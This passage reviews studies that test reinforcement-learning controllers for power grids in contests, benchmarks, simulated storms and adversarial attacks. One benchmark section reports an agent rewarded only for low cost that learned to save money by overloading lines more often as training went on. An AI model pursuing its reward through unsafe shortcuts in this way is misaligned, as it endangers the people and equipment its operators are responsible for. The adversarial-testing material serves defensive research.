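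One December week shows what Baidu's winning agent could do and where it failed. At 6 a.m. the opponent disconnected a heavily loaded high-voltage line, and power shifted to smaller lines nearby while demand kept rising. Over the next four hours, the agent took 20 actions, some in coordinated sequences of three to five, and kept the grid running after every other agent had failed. Marot and colleagues call some of these sequences superhuman because people find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions.

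The same agent failed after a later attack that they think a human could most probably have handled. However, they also list this week as one of two that were nearly impossible. Both judgements come from studying a replay, so the contest does not show how a trained operator would have done.

Learning accounts for only part of these results. Every learned agent in the top ten used the simulator to check the actions its network proposed. Huawei's team first built an expert system that simulated 200 chosen actions and scored 40 to 45. A neural network trained to imitate this system scored about 40, and further training with RL raised its score to close to 50. Learning therefore added perhaps five to ten points to the expert system's score.

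### Unfamiliar mixes of generation

The contest's adaptability track had no opponent. It tested agents on the full 118-substation grid with shares of renewable energy they had not seen in training. The training data covered five energy mixes with 10% to 30% renewables, and the tests used shares of about 17%, 22%, 27% and 32%.

Every week at 17% or 22% was completed by at least one agent. The seven weeks that none completed were all at 27% or 32%. Only the 32% mix lay outside the training range, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failures. Three of the seven began with so many overloads that they looked impossible. In several others, the agents had trouble moving surplus renewable power away from one substation.

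Learning gave almost no advantage on this track. Baidu won with 51.06, but the runner-up scored 49.32 with an expert system that simulated up to 200 switching actions from an ordered list.

### Scoring warnings of failure

Because even the best agents failed regularly, the organisers changed the question in 2021. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, describe a contest in which an agent could also raise an alarm to tell an operator that it expected to fail, and in which of three areas. The total score was

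0.3 × alarm score + 0.7 × operation score.

An agent that completed the week got the full alarm score of 100. If it failed without a valid alarm, it got −200. If it failed after a valid alarm, it got

100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × A,

where m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure, and A is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. The best time for an alarm was 35 minutes ahead. An alarm less than 10 minutes ahead did not count, because an operator would have no time to study the problem, and neither did one more than an hour ahead. For example, an alarm in the right area 20 minutes before a blackout scored 40.

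Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which recovered at 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three, so agents could not raise alarms constantly. The valid period before a failure was 50 minutes long, so an agent that raised 1.5 alarms a day at random would give a valid warning of only about 5% of its failures. The formula did not otherwise penalize false alarms, so it probably understated how much they would bother an operator.

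The test again consisted of 24 weeks on the 36-substation grid, with ten lines open to attack. *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, a talk by Marot (2022), showed how the two best agents failed in the same January week. One lasted 1,997 of the 2,016 steps and scored 43 for its alarm. The other failed at step 790 and scored −200. Across the contest, these agents averaged 0.63 and 0.78 alarms a day.

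Van der Sar and colleagues report that none of the winners published a paper, so they gathered what they could from presentations and code. The first-place agent raised an alarm when it could not find a way to clear an overload. Such an alarm often comes late. If the overloaded line trips after 15 minutes and the blackout follows immediately, the alarm scores at most 20.

Marot, who was RTE's lead AI scientist, concluded in the talk that agents had improved with each contest but were "still far from a near perfect autonomous-only agent". RTE would not deploy such an agent on its own, and operators would not trust it. According to the contest paper, if an agent can fail without warning, operators have to watch it constantly, which may be physically impossible. If they stop watching, they lose track of the grid and are unprepared when they have to take over. The organisers therefore aimed for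 an assistant that calls for help when it needs it, and work in control rooms has since gone in the same direction.

### Month-long episodes in RL2Grid

Competition teams chose their own inputs and sets of actions, which makes it hard to compare their learning methods. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) standardised both in *RL2Grid*. Their group included staff from RTE, the German operator 50Hertz and the British operator National Grid ESO. The benchmark has 39 tasks on grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations, and each episode lasts a month, or about 8,000 steps.

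They trained several standard RL methods, with and without two simple rules. Under the "idle" rule, the agent does nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. The "restore" rule also returns the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time, when the lines are below that level. The table gives average survival time as a share of the month for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used RL methods, choosing among 50 switching actions:

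| Substations | Outages | PPO alone | With idle rule | With restore rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 | Maintenance and opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 | Maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 (with batteries) | Maintenance and opponent | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Standard methods come close to solving the 14-substation grid, but on the larger grids even the best agent survives only about eight or nine days of the month. On those grids, adding a one-line rule improved survival more than switching learning methods did. The main comparison does not include an agent that does nothing, so it is unclear how much of the survival time came from the learned part.

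The versions in the two 118-substation rows differ in their batteries and number of loads as well as in whether they include an opponent, so these rows can't show that an opponent makes the task easier.

These figures are averages over five training runs, smoothed over the last 500 episodes of each, rather than results from a separate test. Marchesini and colleagues also stopped all training after 48 hours. The figures therefore reflect how well each method learns within a time limit, and are weak evidence of how a finished controller would perform.

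Marchesini and colleagues trained agents with explicit safety limits on the 14-substation grid, using a Lagrangian method that penalises violations and raises the penalty for as long as they continue. These agents survived poorly and overloaded lines more than agents trained without the limits, probably because the extra penalties made the task too hard to learn.

### Higher demand and tighter line limits

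The same kind of penalty worked much better on a different task. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to decide every half hour which of 54 generators to run, and at what output, on a 118-bus grid with 186 lines. The agents were trained on British demand data from April to December 2025 and tested on data from January to March 2026. Each learning method had five training runs, each tested on 50 separate days.

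They also tested the agents under two stresses, one with all line limits cut to 85% and one with demand raised by 15%. Neither involves a line outage. The table gives the share of half-hour steps with an overloaded line:

| Method | Cost per day, normal conditions | Overloads, normal conditions | Overloads, limits at 85% | Overloads, demand +15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, rewarded only for low cost | £1.58m | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
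| Cheapest generators first | £2.89m | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalties | £3.50m | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| All generators on | £4.34m | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The agent rewarded only for low cost learned to save money by overloading lines, and it did so more often as training went on. Penalties eliminated most of the overloads and all of the shortfalls in reserve power.

Keeping every generator running, a rule that needs no learning, was still safer under all three conditions. The penalised agent saved £840,000 a day compared with that rule but caused more overloads. Its overload rate was less than twice the rule's in normal conditions and three times the rule's with tighter line limits. No method met the benchmark's target of zero overloads.

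### Learned choices and direct simulation

An alternative to learning which action to take is to simulate every available action and choose the best. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control in Power Grids*, used this "greedy" search as a comparison for an agent that combines RL with a prediction of physical risk. Their agent acts only when the most heavily loaded line passes a threshold. A neural network then predicts the highest line loading that would follow each action, and the agent keeps the few hundred actions with the lowest predictions. It scores each of them as

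ℓ(a) − (β/τ) × risk(a),

where ℓ(a) is the learned policy's preference for action a, risk(a) the predicted loading, and β and τ settings that control how much the prediction counts.

The test for each grid used five week-long episodes that were not in the training data. On the 14-substation grid, both the agent and the greedy search completed every week. On the 36-substation grid, which had maintenance but no opponent, the agent lasted an average of 1,774 of 2,017 steps, compared with 1,391 for plain PPO. The greedy search did better than both, and the agent earned 94.6% of the greedy search's reward.

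Dogoulis and Cordy stress that their agent needed less than a millisecond per decision on the 36-substation grid, while the greedy search needed 184 milliseconds. This difference hardly matters for operating the grid, since a decision is due only every five minutes. But the 2020 contest allowed 30 minutes of computing for all 24 weeks, and at 184 milliseconds per step the greedy search would have taken about two and a half hours. Such time limits favour learned agents and may explain part of their lead over simulation in the contests.

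The hardest case had 118 substations, maintenance, and an opponent that could disconnect up to three lines at once, one in each area. There the results were:

- PPO lasted an average of 113 steps, or about nine and a half hours.
- The risk-informed agent lasted 435 steps, or 36 hours.
- An agent adapted from the winner of a 2023 contest, which engineers had tailored to this grid, lasted 718 steps, or 60 hours.

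Dogoulis and Cordy could not use the tailored agent on the other grids because it was too specific to this one. Its lead may also come partly from a restriction they placed on their own agent, which could take only one action per step although the rules allowed several. But even the tailored agent survived, on average, for little more than a third of the week.

### Runtime shields

Simulation can also serve as a safety check on a learned policy. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a policy that proposes an action and a runtime shield that simulates it one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the shield blocks the action and the agent does nothing. Another part of the paper describes a version that looks for the most similar acceptable action instead.

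Malik tested controllers on the 14-substation grid in 20 episodes, each starting with a forced line outage and lasting at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. An ordinary RL agent survived 50 steps on average. An RL agent with a shield survived 158, and the shield blocked about 24 actions per episode. A shielded two-level agent, whose upper level chose from a small set of switching actions, completed all 200 steps.

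The shield blocked only one of the two-level agent's actions every four episodes, so it can't have contributed much to that result. The restricted set of actions may have mattered more, but the outage test does not include the two-level agent without its shield.

On a larger grid with 59 lines, all four versions that Malik compared, including the ordinary RL agent without a shield, survived all 200 steps. That test was too easy to show whether a shield prevents blackouts. The highest line loading was also nearly the same, at 88% for the ordinary agent and 87% for the two-level agent with its shield.

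In the outage test, the shielded RL agent's highest line loading averaged 114%, which doesn't support Malik's description of the safety limits as "hard invariants". A shield can only choose among the available actions, and after an outage there may be none that brings every line below its limit. In the two-line example, suppose the surviving line is at 150% and switching in another route would reduce it to 110%. The shield would block the switch because 110% is still above the limit, and the line would stay at 150% until it tripped. A better rule would compare each action with doing nothing.

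The shield also looks only one step ahead, so it would block any sequence that passes through a brief overload on the way to a better layout, and it would allow an action that causes trouble an hour later. It has to simulate every proposed action. This took little time in Grid2Op, and the simulation matched the test grid. On a real grid, the check would be only as accurate as the operator's model and measurements.

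### Limits of the benchmark design

Shared benchmarks make results easy to repeat, and hidden tests catch some mistakes that are not visible in published scores. In the 2020 contest, teams made more than 2,700 submissions in the phase when they could see their scores. One of the leading teams from that phase then lost 10 points on the hidden weeks because it had tuned its agent too closely to the earlier weeks. The other leading teams kept similar scores and stayed in the same order.

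The hidden weeks still came from the same generator of synthetic demand and weather as the training data. Marchesini and colleagues list further differences from real operation:

- Real transmission grids can have thousands of buses.
- The N-1 rule covers every component, while the benchmark's opponent removes lines at random.
- In a real substation, engineers can't connect every piece of equipment to every busbar.

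Grid2Op also assumes perfect measurements and steady-state physics. Engineers disagree about how often they can switch real equipment without wearing it out, so the sequence of 20 actions in four hours that kept the grid running in the December week might be much less attractive to the people who maintain the switches.

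## Simulated tests under extreme weather

In the Grid2Op contests, the opponent disconnects one line at a time, or at most three, while the rest of the grid operates normally. Severe weather can break many lines in the same area within hours. It also changes how much electricity people use, how much wind and solar plants produce, and how soon crews can start repairs. A realistic weather test has to simulate all of these effects.

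### From a storm to a list of outages

Amani, Ardali and Kargarian (2026), in *Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration*, trained an agent to send out repair crews after hurricanes and floods. Their simulator covers most of the chain from weather to repair:

1. It draws a hurricane's pressure, size and speed at random and calculates the wind at each piece of equipment.
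2. A fragility curve turns each wind speed into a probability of failure.
3. The simulator draws which components fail, in a way that makes neighbours tend to fail together.
4. It reveals the damage gradually, as reports would reach a control room.
5. It draws a repair time for each fault and a travel time for each crew, allowing for blocked roads.

The wind at distance r from the centre of the storm is

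V(r) = √[ (BΔp/ρ) × (R/r)^B × e^(−(R/r)^B) ] + V₀,

where Δp is the drop in air pressure at the centre, ρ the density of air, R the distance at which the wind is strongest, B a number between 1 and 3 that sets the shape of the storm, and V₀ an allowance for the storm's own movement.

The usual fragility curve is lognormal:

P(failure at wind speed w) = Φ( (ln w − ln w₅₀) / β ).

Here w₅₀ is the wind speed at which half of such components fail, β sets how gradually the probability rises, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Amani and colleagues use the same formula for floods, with water depth in place of wind speed.

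If we ignore its movement, a storm with a pressure drop of 50 hectopascals and B = 1.5 produces winds of 49 m/s at distance R and 32 m/s at 3R. If w₅₀ is 60 m/s and β is 0.2, a tower has a 16% chance of failing at R and a 0.09% chance at 3R. A modest error in the wind speed therefore causes a large error in the number of outages.

Fragility curves can come from engineering models or from damage records. *Cyclone preparedness strategies for regional power transmission systems in data-scarce coastal regions* (2021) fitted one to damage records from a network of 41,814 towers in India. The study sorted the towers into 30 groups by the strongest gust at each site, then calculated the share damaged in each group. Only 87 towers had collapsed and 41 had partial damage, so even a network this large had few failures at each wind speed.

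In a heat wave or cold spell, changes in where power is used can matter as much as broken equipment. Homes and businesses normally made up 50% to 74% of the daily peak load served in Texas, but 83% during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, according to *Assessing the Potential for Building Sector Retrofits to Mitigate ERCOT Electricity Shortfalls* (2024). Raising every customer's demand by the same percentage in a simulation would therefore put some of the extra load in the wrong places.

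### Why correlated outages matter

Suppose that ten lines each have a 1% chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing five or more is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 10,

or about 0.0000024%. That is one hour in 41 million.

Suppose the same 1% comes from a 2% chance of a storm in which each line fails with probability 50%. The average number of lines lost per hour is still 0.1, but the chance of losing five or more rises roughly 500,000 times, to 0.02 × 638/1,024, or about 1.2%. At least one line fails in 2.0% of hours, down from 9.6%. A simulator that treats the lines as independent would give a controller too many small problems and almost no large ones. Checking each line's failure rate against past records would not reveal the mistake, because the rates are the same in both cases.

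Forecast errors produce this kind of correlation even when a storm is expected. In the hurricane example, if the pressure drop turns out 20% larger than forecast, wind speeds are about 10% higher everywhere. This one error raises the nearer tower's chance of failing from 16% to 29% and the farther tower's from 0.09% to 0.4%.

*Spatially Dependent Sampling of Component Failures for Power System Preventive Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares correlated and independent line failures on a synthetic Texas grid with 2,749 lines during a simulated Hurricane Harvey. It uses 10,000 scenarios with correlated wind errors and another 10,000 with independent failures. Each line had nearly the same probability of failing in both sets, but many lines failed together in more of the correlated scenarios. Accounting for the correlation added less than 25 seconds of computing time.

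They then used an optimisation program, rather than a learned controller, to schedule generators ahead of the storm. A schedule based on the ten worst correlated scenarios handled severe cases well, but one based on the ten worst independent scenarios did not. The test cases came from the correlated set, so the experiment shows how planning for independent failures goes wrong if real failures are correlated in this way. An agent trained on independent outages would probably have the same weakness. Averaged over all the test cases, the schedule based on the worst correlated scenarios cost about 18% more than an ordinary one with a 10% reserve, while one based on ten random correlated scenarios cost 8% less.

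Simulated tests still commonly draw each line's failure independently. Adhikari and Hasnat (2026), in *Electrical Power Grid Reliability Assessment Exposed to Straight Line Winds*, did this for a standard 118-bus grid laid over a map of Wyoming. Of 20,000 scenarios with at least one outage, 73.7% lost a single line and 0.7% lost four or more. Yet their introduction describes a 1982 storm in which a 500 kV tower collapsed and hit a parallel line, contributing to an outage for more than five million customers. Their method cannot simulate that chain of events. They also derived wind speeds from annual averages at 19 weather stations, so the scenarios represent ordinary windy weather better than a single severe storm.

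In Adhikari and Hasnat's simulation, an average initial loss of 1.3 lines led to another 8.6 lines tripping when nobody intervened. They had to invent the line limits, so the figure is weak evidence of how a real grid would behave, but a run without intervention is a useful baseline for any controller.

### Learned controllers in simulated storms and fires

In two other recent experiments, learned controllers acted before or during the event. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (Wu, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to charge and discharge batteries in a microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own when a typhoon cuts it off. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Raut, Zhao and Moreira, 2026) trained an agent to switch off power lines that might start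 a wildfire, as utilities in California have done widely since 2019.

| Study | Grid | Source of weather | Learned agent | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | Local grids with 13 and 123 buses | Synthetic Category 2–4 hurricanes and floods | 28 MWh of demand unserved (median) | Repeated optimisation: 30; greedy rule: 44 |
| Wu and colleagues | Microgrid with 33 buses | Random disconnections, no storm data | 1.72 MW of load shed per day | Optimisation: 4.12; another RL method: 0.96; simple rule: about 0 |
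| Raut and colleagues | Local grid with 138 buses | Assumed probabilities of line failure | 0.20 line failures per day | Two fixed layouts: 1.14 and 11.06 |

Amani and colleagues' agent clearly beat the greedy rule, which sends crews wherever the immediate benefit per hour is greatest. Its lead over repeated optimisation was small and disappeared in the harder events. In the worst quarter of the 300 test scenarios, the agent left at least 37 MWh unserved, compared with at least 36 for the optimisation program. Amani and colleagues emphasise that the agent decides in 8 milliseconds while the program takes about 30 seconds. The difference in speed probably matters less than they suggest, since crews take far longer than that to travel and make repairs.

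In Wu and colleagues' test, a simple rule that kept the batteries about half full at all times protected customers best. It shed almost no load but cost an average of $41.51 a day, compared with $35.18 for the learned agents. Which is better depends on the price assigned to power cuts, and a higher price would favour the rule. Wu and colleagues set it at $1.50 per MWh, only three times the cost of running a generator, whereas Raut and colleagues used $2,000 per MWh in their extreme case. When three of the five battery agents stopped working, the microgrid shed slightly less load, 1.55 MW a day, and cost more to run. The learned agents therefore seem to have reduced costs rather than load shedding.

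The simulated typhoon was also unusually easy for the agents to handle. Wu and colleagues represented it as a bell-shaped curve of the probability of losing the connection to the main grid, followed by an outage of three to four hours. They told the agents how long remained until the risk peaked. The solar output and demand came from European records for July and August 2022 and had no link to the simulated storm, so solar panels could keep producing normally during the typhoon.

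In Raut and colleagues' extreme case, a line in the fire zone has up to a 90% chance of failing once it carries more than 10% of its capacity. The agent cut off four groups of customers, which left almost no power crossing the zone. This deliberate outage cost less than the failures it prevented, and the total cost was 17% below that of the better baseline.

The two baselines each kept one layout for the whole day. One assumed the risk rises gradually with the power flow, and the other ignored the flow. The agent had trained in a simulator with the true, sudden jump in risk, so the comparison largely measures the value of having the right risk model. On a 54-bus grid with milder conditions, the agent's average cost was 8% to 11% lower than the better baseline's, but its cost varied about ten times as much between runs.

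Other researchers have tested agents on restoring supply after a disaster. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin, 2026) tested an agent that used local generators and batteries to restore power to hospitals and other critical customers on grids with 13 and 123 buses. The agent reduced the average interruption time by 27% to 41% compared with the baselines, which included an optimisation method. It adapted to each new outage with two to four extra training episodes, so the policy that acts in an emergency is not exactly the one engineers tested beforehand. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (Jacob, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) ran 300 outage scenarios on a 123-bus grid. An agent given more information about how the network is connected delivered up to 6% more power than a comparable RL agent.

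### Whether the test storms were worse than the training storms

Raut and colleagues trained a separate agent for each level of fire risk and tested it only at that level, so even the "extreme" agent had trained on extreme conditions. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how an agent would act in a storm worse than any it trained on, which it will eventually face. They could have learned more by testing each agent at the other levels too.

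Amani and colleagues included events outside the training range but pooled them with the rest. If those events made up a quarter of the 300 scenarios, the agent could have failed badly in all of them and the median would still have come from an event within that range. Wu and colleagues drew their 16 test days from the same data as the training days. They also ran a harder case, with solar output 15% lower and demand 15% higher than forecast, and the load shed rose from 1.72 to 2.77 MW a day.

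In an earlier experiment, *Reinforcement Learning based Proactive Control for Transmission Grid Resilience to Wildfire* (2021) combined a model of a spreading fire with a transmission grid. The agent prevented overloads that methods without foresight struggled to avoid. It still performed well when fires started in random places, although a fixed starting point was easier.

Pan and colleagues reported their stressed tests separately from the routine ones. The stressed tests used either higher demand or tighter line limits. These are also the main effects of a heat wave on a grid, where line limits tighten because hot air cools the lines less. But the benchmark never applies both stresses at once, as a heat wave would. Tests of learned controllers under realistic heat or cold seem to be rare.

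### What the scenarios leave out

Most of these simulations model only the electric grid. In a severe cold spell, gas wells and pipelines can freeze, which leaves power plants without fuel. Some gas equipment also runs on electricity, so a controller that sheds load in the wrong place could reduce the fuel supply further. None of the three experiments in the table models these effects.

Communications also usually keep working in these simulations. Raut and colleagues' agent always knows which lines are available, although a storm can also cut the links that carry this information. Amani and colleagues' simulation is more realistic because it reveals damage over time. Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos (2026), in *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems*, reviewed 120 studies and concluded that most examine physical damage, operations and digital systems separately or in pairs.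 In their own simulations of attacks on a 39-bus grid, combined failures reduced a resilience index nearly eight times as much as isolated failures. They designed the index to include interactions between these parts, so the size of this difference depends on how strongly they assumed the parts affect each other.

The simulated tests also mostly leave out human operators. Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos describe how, after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, staff rerouted power, chose which customers to restore first and positioned crews. A baseline that keeps one layout for 24 hours is much weaker than an experienced control room, so beating it does not show that an agent would improve on current practice.

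One approach is to replay a real disaster. *An Open-source Model for Simulation and Corrective Measure Assessment* (2021) provides a synthetic Texas grid with public data on generation and demand during the February 2021 blackout. *A Preliminary Study on the Role of Energy Storage and Load Rationing* (2021) used a 2,000-bus version to replay 15 to 18 February and closely matched the actual load shedding. The recorded load after shedding was one of the inputs, so the match is weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy than it would otherwise be.

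A replay includes the power plants that failed for lack of gas, even if nobody models the gas network. However, those failures would happen at their recorded times whatever the controller did. A replay also covers only one event, and an agent trained on it could learn that particular sequence.

Generated storms provide more variety than recorded ones. The tester can lower a hurricane's central pressure, move its track or slow it down, and Li and colleagues' method can also take correlated winds directly from physical or AI weather models. Testers can therefore account for a changing climate, in which past records understate some hazards. But simulating storms stronger than any on record relies on the fragility curve at wind speeds for which there may be no damage records.

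## Simulated tests with false measurements and hostile agents

An attacker, unlike a storm, can choose to disable the equipment whose loss would do the most harm. To test a controller against deliberate attacks, researchers add a program to the simulation that works against the controller. In some experiments, this program falsifies the measurements the controller receives. In others, it disconnects lines or takes control of some of the grid's generators and other devices.

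### False measurements

A perturbation changes the measurements an agent sees but not the true state of the grid, so the agent may respond sensibly to a problem that does not exist. In the two-line example, suppose both lines carry 75 MW but a false reading shows 110 MW on one of them. An agent that opens that line to protect it would push all 150 MW onto the other and cause a real overload.

In 2025, researchers at INESC TEC, a research institute in Portugal, tested a Grid2Op agent on a 14-bus grid by altering its input measurements in three ways. The first was to add random errors. The second was gradient-based, using the neural network's derivatives to find the small change in its inputs that would most alter its output. The third used a second agent, which had learned by trial and error which false readings did the most damage. The researchers ran 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps, or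 four weeks.

The researchers measured robustness by how much the perturbations changed the agent's behaviour and reward, and resilience by how well the agent recovered after its performance dropped. For example, an agent might normally earn a reward of 100 an hour, then earn 60 when false readings begin and 90 two hours later. The drop of 40 counts against its robustness, while the recovery of 30 counts towards its resilience. An agent that blacks out the grid cannot recover, so its resilience score is hard to interpret without its survival time.

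Random errors mostly left reward and survival time above 90% of normal, while the learned perturbations pushed all three of the study's main measures below 30% of normal. For survival over a four-week episode, 90% is about 25 days and 30% is about eight. Standard RL methods come close to solving the 14-bus grid when measurements are correct, so the task's difficulty can't explain much of this drop. The EU project behind the study now includes perturbation agents in a test framework with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results.

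Results of this kind are hard to interpret without knowing how a conventional controller would have done. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, included one. They trained agents with two RL methods, PPO and A2C, to regulate voltage on grids with 6 and 39 buses. The conventional controller was a model predictive controller, which calculates its actions from simplified equations of the grid. All perturbations stayed within 5%. The table gives the average reward over 200 tests on the 39-bus grid, where values closer to zero are better:

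| Controller | Correct measurements | Random errors | Targeted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |

With correct measurements, A2C did as well as the conventional controller. Targeted errors multiplied A2C's penalty by almost six and the conventional controller's by 1.7. PPO did better with random errors than with correct measurements, which suggests that its training had not reached a good policy.

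Chen and colleagues also attacked an agent that switches lines in Grid2Op, and its average survival fell from about 18 steps (an hour and a half) to 5. This result deserves little weight because the agent failed quickly even without an attack. They also report a standard deviation of 495 steps for the test with random errors, which is impossible for 200 survival times that average 14.

A more recent experiment shows that the choice of measure can also change which attack looks more harmful. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, attacked an agent that adjusts voltage equipment once an hour on a 123-bus local grid with 20 solar plants. Over 50 simulated days, the agent allowed 650 voltage violations with correct measurements, 3,000 when a gradient-based attack altered the voltage readings in a single calculation, and 5,437 when the attack refined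 its changes over 20 rounds. Yet the average reward was lower under the single-step attack (−23.3) than under the refined one (−20.0).

### Why random errors are a weak test

Random errors in many measurements mostly cancel out, but an opponent can choose errors that all push in the same direction. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions by adding up 400 equally weighted measurements, each wrong by one unit, up or down. If the errors are random and independent, their total has a standard deviation of √400 = 20. If an opponent chooses the sign of every error, the total can reach 400, which is 20 times that standard deviation.

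Random errors could produce the same pattern, but the chance that their total reaches even 200 is less than one in 10²¹, so no feasible number of random tests would find it. For n equally influential measurements, the total from chosen errors is √n times the typical total from random ones, so random tests become less informative as the grid gets larger. Real neural networks do not simply add up their inputs, so the exact ratio would be different, but this gap is the main reason an agent can pass every test with random noise and still fail a targeted one.

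The same argument applies much less to line disconnections. There are far fewer of them to choose from, so random outages can be a severe test. If an opponent can disconnect any of ten lines and picks one at random 17 times, it has an 83% chance of picking the worst one at least once.

### Opponents that learn which lines to disconnect

The best-known experiment with a learned opponent dates from 2021. Pan and colleagues tested the agent from KAIST, a South Korean university, which had won the first of the 2020 contests, and Baidu's agent, which won the robustness track later that year. Their opponent could disconnect a line every 50 steps, or about every four hours, choosing from around a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues had already excluded the lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. The table gives the average number of steps survived in ten test scenarios of up to three days,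 or 864 steps:

| Opponent | KAIST, 14 substations | KAIST, 36 substations | Baidu, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Random, favouring heavily loaded lines | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned | 160 | 35 | 7 |

Pan and colleagues summarise this as a performance drop of over 90%. Survival did fall by 95% and 99% on the larger grid, but it fell by only 80% on the smaller one. Random disconnections alone reduced survival by 58% to 93%. On the larger grid, the learned opponent shortened the KAIST agent's survival only slightly more than a random one did. Baidu's agent lasted almost nine hours against the random opponent but only 35 minutes against the learned one.

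Both agents had done far better in the contests. The opponent in the robustness track disconnected one line a day, while this one could attack nearly six times as often. Pan and colleagues did not check whether any controller could survive each sequence, so some of the failures may have been unavoidable. But an agent they later retrained lasted much longer against the same opponent, which means many of them were avoidable.

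They also tested whether an opponent trained against one agent could defeat another. In these runs, the KAIST agent survived 790 steps without an opponent:

- An opponent trained against the KAIST agent itself cut this to 18 steps.
- One trained against a third-place agent, called Nanyang, cut it to 118.
- One trained against a weak baseline agent left it at 444.

A tester who used only the last of these opponents would have concluded that the KAIST agent keeps more than half of its survival time under attack. The strongest opponent also cut the Nanyang agent's survival from 451 steps to 98, while the opponent trained against that agent cut it to 186, so keeping a controller's design secret is not enough to protect it.

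The KAIST agent lasted longer than the Nanyang agent in calm conditions but failed sooner against the two stronger opponents, so an operator who compared only their ordinary scores would have chosen the more fragile agent.

### Hostile agents with devices of their own

An attacker who takes over some of a grid's equipment can keep acting throughout an episode, as the controller does. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (Fischer, Memmen and colleagues, 2018) builds on this idea by placing two groups of agents, attackers and defenders, on one simulated grid. The groups control different devices but may see the same measurements. They have opposite goals and affect each other only through the grid. Both groups learn, so each faces an opponent whose behaviour keeps changing.

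The grid in Fischer and colleagues' demonstration had four generators, six transformers and six loads. The attacker controlled every device of one type, as if a single security flaw had exposed them all, and the defender controlled the generators and loads. The attacker won by pushing the average voltage more than 5% above its nominal value.

Fischer and colleagues could not say why the defender lost, but they suggest that the order in which the agents acted may have contributed. The reward was also crude because it depended on the average voltage across the grid, which can be normal even when voltage is too high in some places and too low in others. One small run is not enough to tell whether the grid favoured the attacker or the defender had learned badly.

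*The Adversarial Resilience Learning Architecture for AI-based Modelling, Exploration, and Operation* (Veith, Wenninghoff and Frost, 2020) moved the contest to a model of a city's grid with 40 loads and 51 MW of local generation. The defender started with 10,000 points and lost some whenever the attacker forced equipment offline. Equipment disconnected when conditions broke the grid's connection rules, so the attacker had to work out how to cause that with the devices it had. The agents received only unlabelled numbers and did not know what any sensor or control was. Veith and colleagues report that the agents could still function effectively. Such an attacker is useful to testers because it may find weaknesses that engineers never thought to list.

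It may also find them without revealing how. *Putting smart agents through their paces* (2025), an article in the University of Oldenburg's research magazine *Einblicke*, describes the original agents' lack of any explanation as a fundamental flaw that matters for use in critical infrastructure.

In a newer experiment, the opponent calculates its attack instead of learning it. Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, trained an agent to protect grids with 30 and 57 buses using batteries. Each step has three stages:

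1. An optimisation program finds the cheapest safe output for every generator.
2. A second program acts as the attacker. It reduces the output of up to four generators in whatever way most raises costs and strains the grid.
3. The agent charges or discharges the batteries to bring voltages and line flows back within limits.

Early in training, a correction moved the agent's unsafe actions towards safe ones. The researchers gradually withdrew this correction and relied on Lagrangian penalties instead. The finished agent stayed within every limit in all 500 test scenarios. On average, its costs differed from an optimisation program's by 5.2% on the smaller grid and 2.0% on the larger one.

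The paper also refers to 5,000 test scenarios. By the rule of three, 500 scenarios without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.6%, and 5,000 would put it below 0.06%. Both bounds apply only to the kind of worst-case attacks used in training.

Several assumptions also helped the defender. The attacker could reach only generators with a battery beside them, and each battery held 1,000 MWh, enough for at least 12 hours at full power. Another generator, outside the attacker's reach, made up for the remaining shortfall. In the example that Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues describe in detail, the attack overloaded lines, but the lowest voltage was 0.97 per unit, which is within the limits.

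They emphasise that the agent decides in 0.21 milliseconds, 817 times faster than direct optimisation, which would therefore take about 0.17 seconds. Their steady-state simulation can't show whether that delay would matter.

### Whether training against one opponent protects against another

Pan and colleagues gave the KAIST agent extra training against different opponents and then tested each version against all of them. These are separate runs on the 36-substation grid, so the first row differs slightly from the earlier figures:

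| Opponent in extra training | Steps survived, no opponent | Steps survived, random opponent | Steps survived, learned opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Random, favouring heavily loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 333 |

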